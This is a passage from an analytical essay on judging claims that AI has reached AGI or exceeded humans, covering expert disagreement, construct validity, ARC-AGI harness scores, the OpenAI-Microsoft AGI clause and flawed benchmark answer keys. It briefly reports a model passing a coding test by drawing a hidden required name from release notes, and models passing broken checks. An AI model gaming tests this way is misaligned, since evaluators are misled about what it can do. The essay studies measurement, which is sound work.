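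People's reactions differed as much in their standards as in their answers. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected several of these reactions within four days of the launch.

| Who | Has AGI arrived? | Standard or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February | Yes, before Astra | Almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Yes, in his personal view | No sharp threshold |
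| Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | Yes, with Astra | None reported |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, shortly before the launch | Calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" | Thinks the term very poorly defined |
| ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles | Makes no such claim | Its puzzles can't prove AGI |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | Very doubtful | Matching all human cognitive abilities |
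| Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney | No, on the public evidence | No definition stable enough to judge by |

Walsh said he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He could be right without contradicting Chen and colleagues. A machine that could do 95% of the cognitive tasks people can do would have general intelligence if the standard is "almost all" of those tasks, but not if it is "all", so the two sides could agree about every test result and still disagree about AGI.

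Rebecca Johnson criticised the standards themselves. She said the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on what a society happens to pay for and leaves out things like care and ethical judgement. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant, and smarter at what, in which environments and with which tools. In her view, experts have no common threshold for recognising AGI, and she doesn't expect a high score to supply one.

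Even people who wanted to judge Astra by its scores had trouble. It scored 99.9% on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles in a set-up that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and 62.7% in the standard one. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI changed several published figures after the launch, and that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blamed the practice of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the best result. On an independent index of general reasoning, Astra was level with the model it replaced. But Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called it the best model they had ever tested and a "meaningful step change", though he still declined to call it AGI.

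This is evidence that experts don't recognise such a threshold together, but it is limited. Brockman and Huang both profit when people believe that AGI has arrived, since Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. Walsh and Rebecca Johnson are two academics who answered one magazine's questions, and nobody had surveyed the field. The table shows that informed people disagreed, but not how many were on each side.

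Information Age also doesn't compare anyone's standard before the launch with their standard after it, so it doesn't show anyone retreating. Walsh's demand for *all* human abilities is very strict, but the article doesn't report whether he asked for less when machines were weaker. To catch an expert moving the goalposts, someone would have to write down her standard before the next model arrives. Walsh came close to doing this, because his bet names an eight-year-old's abilities as the mark to reach, though the bet would be better if he listed the tasks.

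In chess, everyone could name the day the machine beat the champion, because the rules determined who had won. Brockman expected people to date AGI by looking back in a couple of years and asking when it had arrived. Hofstadter had also revised his view of Deep Blue in retrospect, long after the match. Experts may eventually agree that the threshold was crossed sometime in 2025 or 2026, even though they didn't agree at the time.

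## When changing the test is justified

The second premise of the historical argument is that tests lost their status because of the observers, not because anyone had learnt something about the tests or the machines. Hofstadter's change of mind about chess is a counterexample, since Deep Blue had disproved something he believed. People who defend changing the tests claim more generally that a machine's success can show a test was never a good one for machines, even if it had always worked for people.

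### What a test stands in for

The defence has four steps.

1. A tester cares about a wide ability that she can't observe directly, so she tests something narrower.
2. In people, doing well on the narrow test goes with having the wide ability.
3. A machine does well on the narrow test by a route that doesn't need the wide ability.
4. Therefore the test was wrong for the machine, and the tester may replace it without changing what she was looking for.

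Psychologists would say that such a test lacks *construct validity* for machines. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct is a quantity, such as skill at mathematical reasoning, that we can't measure directly the way we measure height. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is meant to.

Suppose 1,000 people sit a written exam for accountants, and 600 of them would do the job well. Of those 600, 570 pass, as do 20 of the 400 who would do it badly. An employer who hires one of the 590 who passed has a 97% chance of getting a good accountant. The exam leaves out most of the job, such as noticing that a client's invoices look odd, but people who have learnt enough to pass have nearly always learnt those parts too.

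Now a program sits the exam. It has memorised every past paper, and the examiners reuse their questions, so it has a 95% chance of passing whether or not it could do the job. How much a pass should change the employer's mind depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good at the job})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad at the job})}$$

For people the ratio is 0.95/0.05, so a pass multiplies the odds that the candidate is good by 19. For the program it is 0.95/0.95, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The employer can therefore trust the exam for people and ignore it for the program without being prejudiced.

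But she has to show that the program is in this position, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several kinds of validity she could check. For *predictive validity*, she could give the program a month of real accounts and see whether its exam score predicted how well it did. For *convergent validity*, she could set it a second accountancy exam with new questions and see whether the scores agree. For *discriminant validity*, she could check that its exam scores don't simply follow its scores on tests of something else, such as memory. If the program keeps the accounts well, the exam result was correct, and an employer who still refuses to count it can no longer defend her refusal.

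The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test for AI, failed in roughly this way. It asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The jug wouldn't fit into the cupboard because it was too big." If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the jug to the cupboard. The designers wanted questions that a program couldn't answer from statistics about large collections of text. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, statistical methods did far better than anyone had anticipated, at least on the existing questions. The designers were therefore wrong about what it takes to pass, but the programs may still have understood the sentences, because a sufficiently good statistical method might amount to understanding. To show that they didn't, a critic would have to find related questions that the programs couldn't answer but anyone who understood the sentences could.

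In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to solve sums by tapping his hoof. Investigators then changed the test by using questioners who didn't know the answers. Hans usually failed, because he had been watching for small involuntary movements that people made when he reached the right number. Hardly anyone thinks it was unfair to change the test after he had passed it.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats the horse as a warning about how people judge AI. She argues that researchers lack good enough ways to measure machine cognition. In the abstract of *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, her 2025 keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS, she wrote that AI systems have outperformed humans on many tests of humanlike abilities but still struggle, in unhumanlike ways, with real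 tasks that need those abilities. She thinks this may be partly because AI researchers neglect the experimental methods that psychologists use on babies and animals, who can't explain their answers. Mitchell has since published six principles for such tests. She has also published work with colleagues on distinguishing *performance*, what a system does on a test, from *competence*, what it is able to do.

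Better methods can raise our estimate of a machine's ability as well as lower it. A test can overstate competence, as it did with Clever Hans, or understate it, as when a child who knows her times tables does badly in a noisy room. Someone who takes Mitchell's advice has to look for both errors.

### Revenue as evidence

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, accepts that people who doubt AI's progress often change their tests unfairly, but says some changes are justified. If someone had shown him Google's model Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He had thought general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning would be enough for AGI. In his view, models had acquired all of these by late 2025, yet AI companies were earning far less than the tens of trillions of dollars a year that knowledge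 workers earn. He concluded that his old definition of AGI had been too narrow.

Patel thinks the missing ability was learning on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him and an AI researcher that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point. In his view, people are valuable because nobody has to build a new training programme for every small task in every laboratory.

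The argument about learning is better than the argument about revenue. Patel rejects the reply that any new technology takes time to spread, because skilled immigrants find work quickly and a model could read a company's entire message archive in minutes. But revenue also depends on price. Pocket calculators took over arithmetic that firms had paid clerks to do, but competition kept calculators so cheap that their makers never earned anything close to the clerks' wages. Patel expects fierce competition between AI companies too. Low revenue is therefore weak evidence that the models lack an ability. A trial of how well they learn a new job would be much stronger evidence.

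Patel expects to do the same thing again. He thinks that by 2030 models will learn better on the job and earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he will be saying AGI still needs "X, Y, and Z". But he has also given a test for AGI, a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and that test could stay the same while his list of the abilities needed to pass it grows. He might sound like a critic who is never satisfied, but he would be correcting a theory about how to build AGI, which is easier to defend than changing what AGI means.

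### Telling a correction from an evasion

In *Summits and Goalposts*, the blogger gus1365199 uses an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to tell fair changes from unfair ones. Lakatos called a research programme *degenerating* if its additions only fitted old observations, and *progressive* if they also predicted something new. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding small extra circles, called epicycles, to explain the planets' movements, but these predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, later astronomers added an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there with his telescope. By this standard, a critic who answers a machine's success with a new test and a new prediction is acting reasonably, while one who only explains the success away is not.

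Four questions make this easier to apply.

- *Did the critic name the new test before the machine passed the old one?* If so, she can't have invented it to avoid conceding.
- *Does the new test follow from a stated reason?* "The program had memorised the questions" is a reason to write new questions, but no reason to ask whether it can move its own chess pieces.
- *Would the critic apply the test to people?* If most people would fail it, it can't show that a machine falls short of human intelligence.
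- *Could any result satisfy her?* If not, her verdict on a particular machine carries no information, since she would have given it anyway.

A change can be fair without passing all four. The people who investigated Clever Hans may well have thought of their test only after he had impressed people, but they had a reason for it, and a person or a horse who could do sums would have passed it. Tim Maudlin's position, that no output alone could show a language model to be intelligent, fails the last question even though he has not changed his standard.

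The same questions apply to enthusiasts, except that the last one becomes whether any result could have shown that the machine had not succeeded. The questions are easiest to answer when people wrote down their standards beforehand.

### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon follow complicated descriptions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had just come out, could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but was likely to put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked to put it on the fox. Vitor thought that such systems lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building general AI. Alexander thought a slightly better language model would probably solve most of it.

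Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Scott Alexander's bet about AI image generators. On 1 June 2025, he and his opponent would give the best image generator five descriptions and have it make ten pictures of each. One description asked for a factory scene in oils, with a man looking at a cat in a top hat. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five descriptions, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

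Three months later Alexander announced that he had already won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked his staff to judge. They accepted only one of the five. The llama didn't clearly have a bell on its tail, for instance, and the red basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim. Forecasters on the website Metaculus then put a 90% chance on Chen declaring the bet won during 2023 (*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, 2022), but in January 2024 his team credited DALL-E 3 with only two. On 1 June 2025 a model in ChatGPT got all five right at the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

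For most of the three years, the optimists wanted a looser standard, and the written terms prevented it. Alexander later thought the judges had been right, because the earlier models got some pictures right by coincidence.

The terms made it easy to win by luck. If a model gets any one picture right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of ten is right is $1-(1-p)^{10}$. With $p$ at 10%, this is 65% for each description, and the chance of succeeding on three or more of the five is about 77%, assuming that the pictures are independent and the descriptions equally hard. A model that got nine out of ten pictures wrong would therefore probably have won the bet. The actual winner did much better than the terms required, since a model with $p$ at 10% would get all five right at the first attempt only once in 100,000 tries.

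Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of language models, replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won on the specific terms, but denied that AI had mastered *compositionality*, the ability to understand or build a whole out of its parts. His objection follows from what the test was for, though it could also look like moving the goalposts. Five descriptions are a small sample of a general ability, and Alexander himself reported a longer one that the winning model couldn't get right, with a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key. At least one version of the objection also predates the result. While models were still failing, Surge AI, which expected the bet to succeed by 2025, had asked how well the test measured image understanding.

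The bet settled who owed $100, but it couldn't settle whether the descriptions were a good measure of compositionality, because the two men had agreed on the pictures and not on what the pictures would prove. A critic who still denies that the model has compositionality could say how many parts a description should have and how often the model should succeed, and check that a human illustrator can meet that standard.

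### A forecasting question that stayed put

Metaculus also asks its forecasters when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, and counts a system only if it can do all of these things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
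- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, judged that models had met three of the four conditions, all but the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd questions to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. But the rules require a single system, which must not be "cobbled together" out of parts specialised for each task, as quoted in the notes of the software designer Andy Matuschak. Someone who rejects Mollick's count for this reason is applying one of the original rules.

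Keeping a test's criteria fixed prevents evasion, but it also stops people from correcting the test as they learn more. Researchers have found that the Winograd questions are easier to answer by statistics than their designers expected, but the criteria still include them. The limit of ten SAT papers was a sensible guard against memorising, but developers now train models on so much of the internet that they would struggle to show that any model met it. And because the rules name one Atari game, a model gets no credit for the much newer games that OpenAI says its models have beaten, such as *Slay the Spire 2*. People could therefore agree that AI had become weakly general, in the ordinary sense, while the question stayed open on a technicality.

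### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt to keep changing a test in a principled way. The AI researcher François Chollet started it in 2019 with a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this definition, a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence, because the system may have practised it extensively. The puzzles therefore have to be new to whoever attempts them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

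| Version | Released | What it tests | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Static puzzles, in which one has to work out a rule from a few examples | The best models began at about 5%, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | Interpreting symbols, combining rules and applying them | The best models came close to the human level in about a year |
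| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring unfamiliar games, working out how they behave, setting goals and planning | Leading models scored under 1% at first, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September |

ARC-AGI-3 drops a player into a simple game on a grid without telling it the rules or the aim. The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and an AI takes a larger number, $a$, it gets the fraction

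$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

of the credit. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that needs three times as many gets a ninth. Later levels count for more, and an AI earns credit only for levels it completes. There are 25 public games, and *Schema* (2026) gives the number of unpublished ones as 110, half of which the organisers use for their own evaluations and half for competitions.

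*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defined success in advance: on first seeing the private games, an AI had to match or exceed people's efficiency on average. The organisers, ARC Prize, also expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, even when it solved a game. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, they reported that this expectation had failed for the best models. In its better set-up, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone and wrote that Astra "clears this bar".

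The two scores came from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, Astra could carry only its written notes from one move to the next. In the other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, it also kept its private reasoning, and the software summarised the conversation when it grew too long.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost all its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game afresh. With the two settings on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI asked for a change only after its models had done badly, and it had an obvious interest in higher scores. But its reason was good, and it passes the question about people, because nobody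 makes human players forget what they were thinking after each move. The test had partly been measuring whether a model could write good notes for itself. Astra's results fit this explanation. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with its reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with a little reasoning. In the adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning off.

ARC Prize kept the standard harness because the harness treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. It now publishes both scores, labelled. This is a fair way to change a test, though people still mixed the scores up. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness.

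ARC Prize set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of moves among those who completed each level. People who gave up on a level were left out of its baseline. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. Both can be true, because the average tester leaves some levels unfinished and loses credit for slow play on others. If the estimate is about right, Astra had probably passed the average person even in the standard harness, and someone who demanded 100% would be asking for more than most people could do.

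ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI isn't a retreat, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The foundation's reason is that the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. A machine could meet the foundation's definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When machines still scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3, gus1365199 judged that releasing an ARC-AGI-4 wouldn't count as moving the goalposts, because each version sets a definite task and comes with a prediction about it.

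This is mostly right, but there are two reasons for caution. The first is that the designers look for tasks that people still do better, so machines start behind on every version, however far ahead they are elsewhere. The series can therefore show that some gap remains, but not that people are more intelligent overall. It would end when nobody could design another test that people find easy and machines find hard, and even then a better designer might succeed.

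The second is that the next version may not be easy for people. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves itself and uses each improvement to make the next. Few of the 500 people who set the baseline could have shown much of either in a 90-minute session. A test of innovation might be very useful, but it would no longer measure how far machines fall short of human intelligence if most people would fail it.

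The series counts against the second premise of the historical argument. Each time ARC Prize replaced a test, it explained what the old one had measured and left out, and when a machine beat the latest test, it announced the result the same day. Other critics may have changed their tests to evade a result rather than to correct a flaw, but nobody can establish the premise by counting how often a test has changed.

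### When the goalposts move nearer

People who want to say a machine has succeeded can also change the standard. Alexander did so for a few weeks in 2022, with $100 at stake. For OpenAI and Microsoft, the definition of AGI affected payments worth billions.

OpenAI's charter still defines AGI by whether systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI had AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when that was. Declaring AGI early would therefore have helped OpenAI and hurt Microsoft, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might do so (Fortune, 2025).

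The Information reported that in 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would count as having AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft by delaying AGI, since OpenAI was losing money and, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Reports differ on how the profit threshold related to the charter's condition about outperforming humans. The Decoder describes it as an addition to that condition, which would make AGI harder to reach. If it replaced the condition, it lowered the standard of ability, because a popular chatbot could earn a fortune from advertising without being better than people at most jobs.

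The agreement of October 2025 took the final decision away from OpenAI by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI it made. The terms that depended on the verdict included OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft, which would continue until the panel verified AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI therefore still stood to gain from an early declaration, but now had to convince the panel. This was an improvement on letting one side decide, although the announcement included neither the experts' names nor the definition they would use.

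Those payments soon stopped depending on the panel's verdict. In February 2026 the two companies said that they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether it had been reached. On 27 April they announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The announcement by OpenAI (2026) doesn't contain the word AGI, but Willison concluded from that phrase that the clause no longer applied. OpenAI gained a limit on what it would owe and the freedom to sell through any cloud company, and Microsoft gained payments that a declaration of AGI could not end. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that Amazon had recently said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, so the companies had commercial reasons for the change that were unrelated to how close AGI was.

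OpenAI also published new principles that month, which mention AGI twice, compared with twelve times in its charter, according to Digital Today. In them, OpenAI asks society to deal with "each successive level of AI capability" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). If AI abilities are as uneven as they seem, it makes sense to stop waiting for a single threshold, but it is an odd step to take before announcing that the threshold has been crossed.

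OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era" 129 days after the amendment. He said AGI has no sharp threshold, so it is hard to say what result could have shown that Astra fell short. Under the agreement of the previous October, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a financial reason to contest it. In September 2026 he could give journalists his personal view without needing the agreement of anyone who stood to lose money by it.

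## Measuring performance above the human range

If OpenAI had formally declared AGI under its 2025 agreement with Microsoft, a panel of experts would have had to judge a system that might be better than they were. According to the measurement argument, they could not have done this well, because human standards stop working above the human level. This is nearly true of the most common kind of AI test, in which people write the answers and supply the score to beat.

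### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on ten of them. A perfect solver scores 90. A weaker system gets 95% of the other 90 questions right, for 85.5 points, and gives the key's wrong answer on six of the ten, for six more. Its total of 91.5 is higher than the perfect solver's.

If the answer key to a 100-question test has ten mistakes, a system can score above 90 only by repeating at least one of them. It can easily pick up these mistakes if it learned from text by the same sort of people who wrote the key. This mattered little while machines were weak, because ten wrong answers can't hide the difference between a system that scores 30 and one that scores 60. Near the top of the scale, they can place a weaker system above a stronger one.

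Some real tests had more errors than this. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by experts for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The update a month later addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In the hardest tier, 19 of the original 50 problems were corrected or removed. If the expected answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on that tier.

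*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the corrections to the benchmark raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly intact. If so, the bad answers had mainly made the models look less capable than they were, and had less effect on which model ranked best.

A computer grades programming tests by running hidden checks on the submitted code. One test, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems based on real bug reports. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden checks look for a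 function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the bug correctly but calls the function something else fails.

That percentage comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. Someone who fixed every bug but couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%, barely above the best models of the time. A model could do better by memorising the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one, its written reasoning showed that it had learned the required name from the software's release notes. This is the same fault as in the example with 100 questions, because a system that had seen the answers could beat one that did the work properly.

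OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 27.4% as broken, and human engineers identified 34.1%. Even if the best model passed every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of those were probably easy to pass, since one of the faults was checks that accept an incomplete fix. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

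OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, though the separate audit supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified also covered only problems that a model often failed. Such a review can find correct answers that the key rejects, but it will miss wrong answers that the key accepts, so its corrections can only raise scores.

These audits show that a flawed answer key can mislead people about a strong system, but also that people can discover the flaws. The engineers could see that a rejected fix was correct once they looked at it, and OpenAI thinks better models now make such flaws easier to find. People stay misled only where nobody can tell, even on a second look, whether the key or the machine is right.

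### Who the humans were

Calling a system "superhuman" also requires a human score, which depends on who took the test. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, paid ten workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, to identify the most common shape in each of 100 pictures containing 20 to 40 shapes. They were right only about 54% of the time on average, presumably because few of them counted. A program that scored 70% would be superhuman by this baseline, but a child who counted the shapes carefully would score higher.

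The size of the group matters most when a machine is compared with the best person in it. Suppose people's scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of five people will typically score about 72, and the best of 500 about 90. A machine that scores 80 would therefore typically beat the best person in the small group but not in the large one, even though both groups were drawn from the same population. One advantage of the median, which ARC Prize used for its testers' scores, is that it doesn't tend to rise as the group grows.

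METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures them against the time people take on tasks instead of the scores people get. A model with a *time horizon* of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A longer scale would need longer tasks, and ideally people to time on them. Timing three people on each of 20 month-long tasks would mean paying for five years of skilled work. That is expensive, but it doesn't require anyone to understand a superior mind, so METR's ceiling is partly a matter of budget. A firmer limit is that a task no person can finish has no human completion time, so it can't be placed on a scale measured in human hours.

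### Contests between machines

Chess players solved this problem by rating players against one another. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose rating is $d$ points below the opponent's can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players have $d = 0$ and expect half a point each. A deficit of 400 gives 1/11, or about nine points in 100 games.

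| Weaker player | Stronger player | Deficit | Weaker player's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 2,800 | Engine, 3,300 | 500 | 5.3 |
| Person, 2,800 | Engine, 3,600 | 800 | 1.0 |
| Engine, 3,300 | Engine, 3,600 | 300 | 15.1 |

The person in the table is about as strong as a world champion, and he loses almost every game to either engine. In a ten-game match he would expect to score half a point against the weaker engine and a tenth of a point against the stronger, so a single lucky draw could make the stronger engine look like the weaker one. When the engines play each other, the result is about 85 to 15, and anyone can tell from that score which is better and by how much. Engines can therefore still be compared at a level where human performance is no longer a useful standard.

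Human and engine ratings are less comparable than they look in the table. Elo ratings depend only on differences between players who meet, directly or through common opponents. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change the predicted results of games between engines. People and engines have separate rating pools and now rarely meet in serious games, so a human rated 2,800 and an engine rated 3,600 are not strictly 800 points apart. To join the two scales, organisers would need a chain of progressively weaker programs leading down to people, with each player close enough in strength to the next for both to win some games.

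A single rating also assumes that a player who usually beats strong opponents will beat weak ones too. Burden asks what we should make of a chess system that could beat the world champion but lose to an amateur. Something like this has happened in Go. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) cites several studies in which researchers found simple strategies that defeat superhuman Go programs by exploiting particular weaknesses. A system with a high rating against its usual opponents may still lose to a different one.

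Contests can measure performance above the human range when the rules determine who won. Forecasters can compete too, because events eventually show who was right, although scoring a forecast about 2040 takes years. But if no later test reveals what a patient had, two medical diagnoses can only be compared as opinions.

### What disagreement between people shows

A machine that learns from human opinions can outperform the people who gave them. Xu and colleagues mention an example from 1970, when the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built simple formulas to imitate experts' predictions, and the formulas predicted better than the experts. One likely reason is that people apply their own rules inconsistently from day to day, while a formula applies them the same way every time.

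Xu and colleagues use the disagreements between people to detect such cases without knowing the right answers. A model and several people, called *annotators*, sort the same items into categories. Xu and colleagues then calculate the highest possible accuracy of the average annotator and the lowest possible accuracy of the model. If the model's lowest is above the average annotator's highest, the model is more accurate.

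Two people who are each right 90% of the time, and whose successes are unrelated, are both right on 81% of items, so they must agree on at least 81%. The same reasoning works in reverse. If two equally accurate people agree on only 81% of items, neither can be right more than $\sqrt{0.81}$, or 90%, of the time. With $K$ annotators, where $\ell_i$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives, the upper limit on their average accuracy is roughly

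$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)},$$

which is the square root of the average rate at which pairs agree. This is an approximation that improves as $K$ grows. A stricter version also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with himself, which makes the limit somewhat higher.

The limit assumes that when one annotator is right, the others are at least as likely to be right as they usually are. Shared mistakes don't invalidate the limit, because they raise the rate of agreement and make it more generous to people. Specialists could violate this assumption. If one annotator reads only French and another only German, they will be right on different items and seldom agree, so the formula will underrate them.

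The lower limit on the model's accuracy is how often it matches the annotators' combined answer, usually a majority vote. This limit also assumes that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than the majority's wrong one. If so, the model's correct answers that are counted as errors will at least offset the shared mistakes that are counted as correct, so its true accuracy can't be below its rate of matching.

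Xu and colleagues applied this to SNLI, a test in which annotators read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Five annotators labelled each of the 10,000 items. Pairs of them agreed about 77% of the time, so the average annotator's accuracy was at most 87.9%, or 90.4% by the stricter formula. SemBERT, a 2020 language model, matched the annotators' combined answer on 91.9% of items. If both assumptions hold, SemBERT was better than the average annotator, and Xu and colleagues put the chance that this result came from sampling error at well under 1%.

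On a test of whether film reviews were positive or negative, the best model also scored above people, with 97.1% against a strict upper limit of 96.0% on human accuracy. However, the test had only 1,821 items, and confidence in the result was between 47% and 62%. When the reviews were sorted into five grades instead of two, no model came out ahead. That doesn't show that people were better, because the comparison used a lower limit on each model's accuracy, which can be well below its real accuracy.

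The assumption about the model is the weak point. It excludes the system in the example with 100 questions, which repeated six of the key's ten mistakes and so could have been right on at most the other four. That system matched the key 91.5% of the time, but its true accuracy was at most 89.5%. Xu and colleagues found that the assumption held for pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the right answers. But their programs had learned from computer-generated pictures with exactly known contents, so they had no human mistakes to copy. SemBERT learned from human labels. If the majority was wrong on 5% of the SNLI items and SemBERT repeated four-fifths of those mistakes, its accuracy was at most 88.9%, which is below the stricter limit for people.

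Xu and colleagues sensibly advise users of their method to check its assumptions on a small set of items with known answers, but this requires someone who knows the answers.

Even if the assumptions hold, the method reveals little about how far ahead a model is. A perfect model would match the majority only as often as the majority is right, so if the majority is right on 93% of items, the perfect model's lower limit is 93%. A slightly worse model that shares a few of the majority's mistakes could match the majority more often. The method is therefore useful for showing that a model has passed the average crowd worker, but it can't rank models beyond that point.

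### Catching a superior system in a contradiction

People can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one figure must be wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through the group. Fluri and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to test AI systems. They look for a set of questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, and check whether the system's answers fit that relationship.

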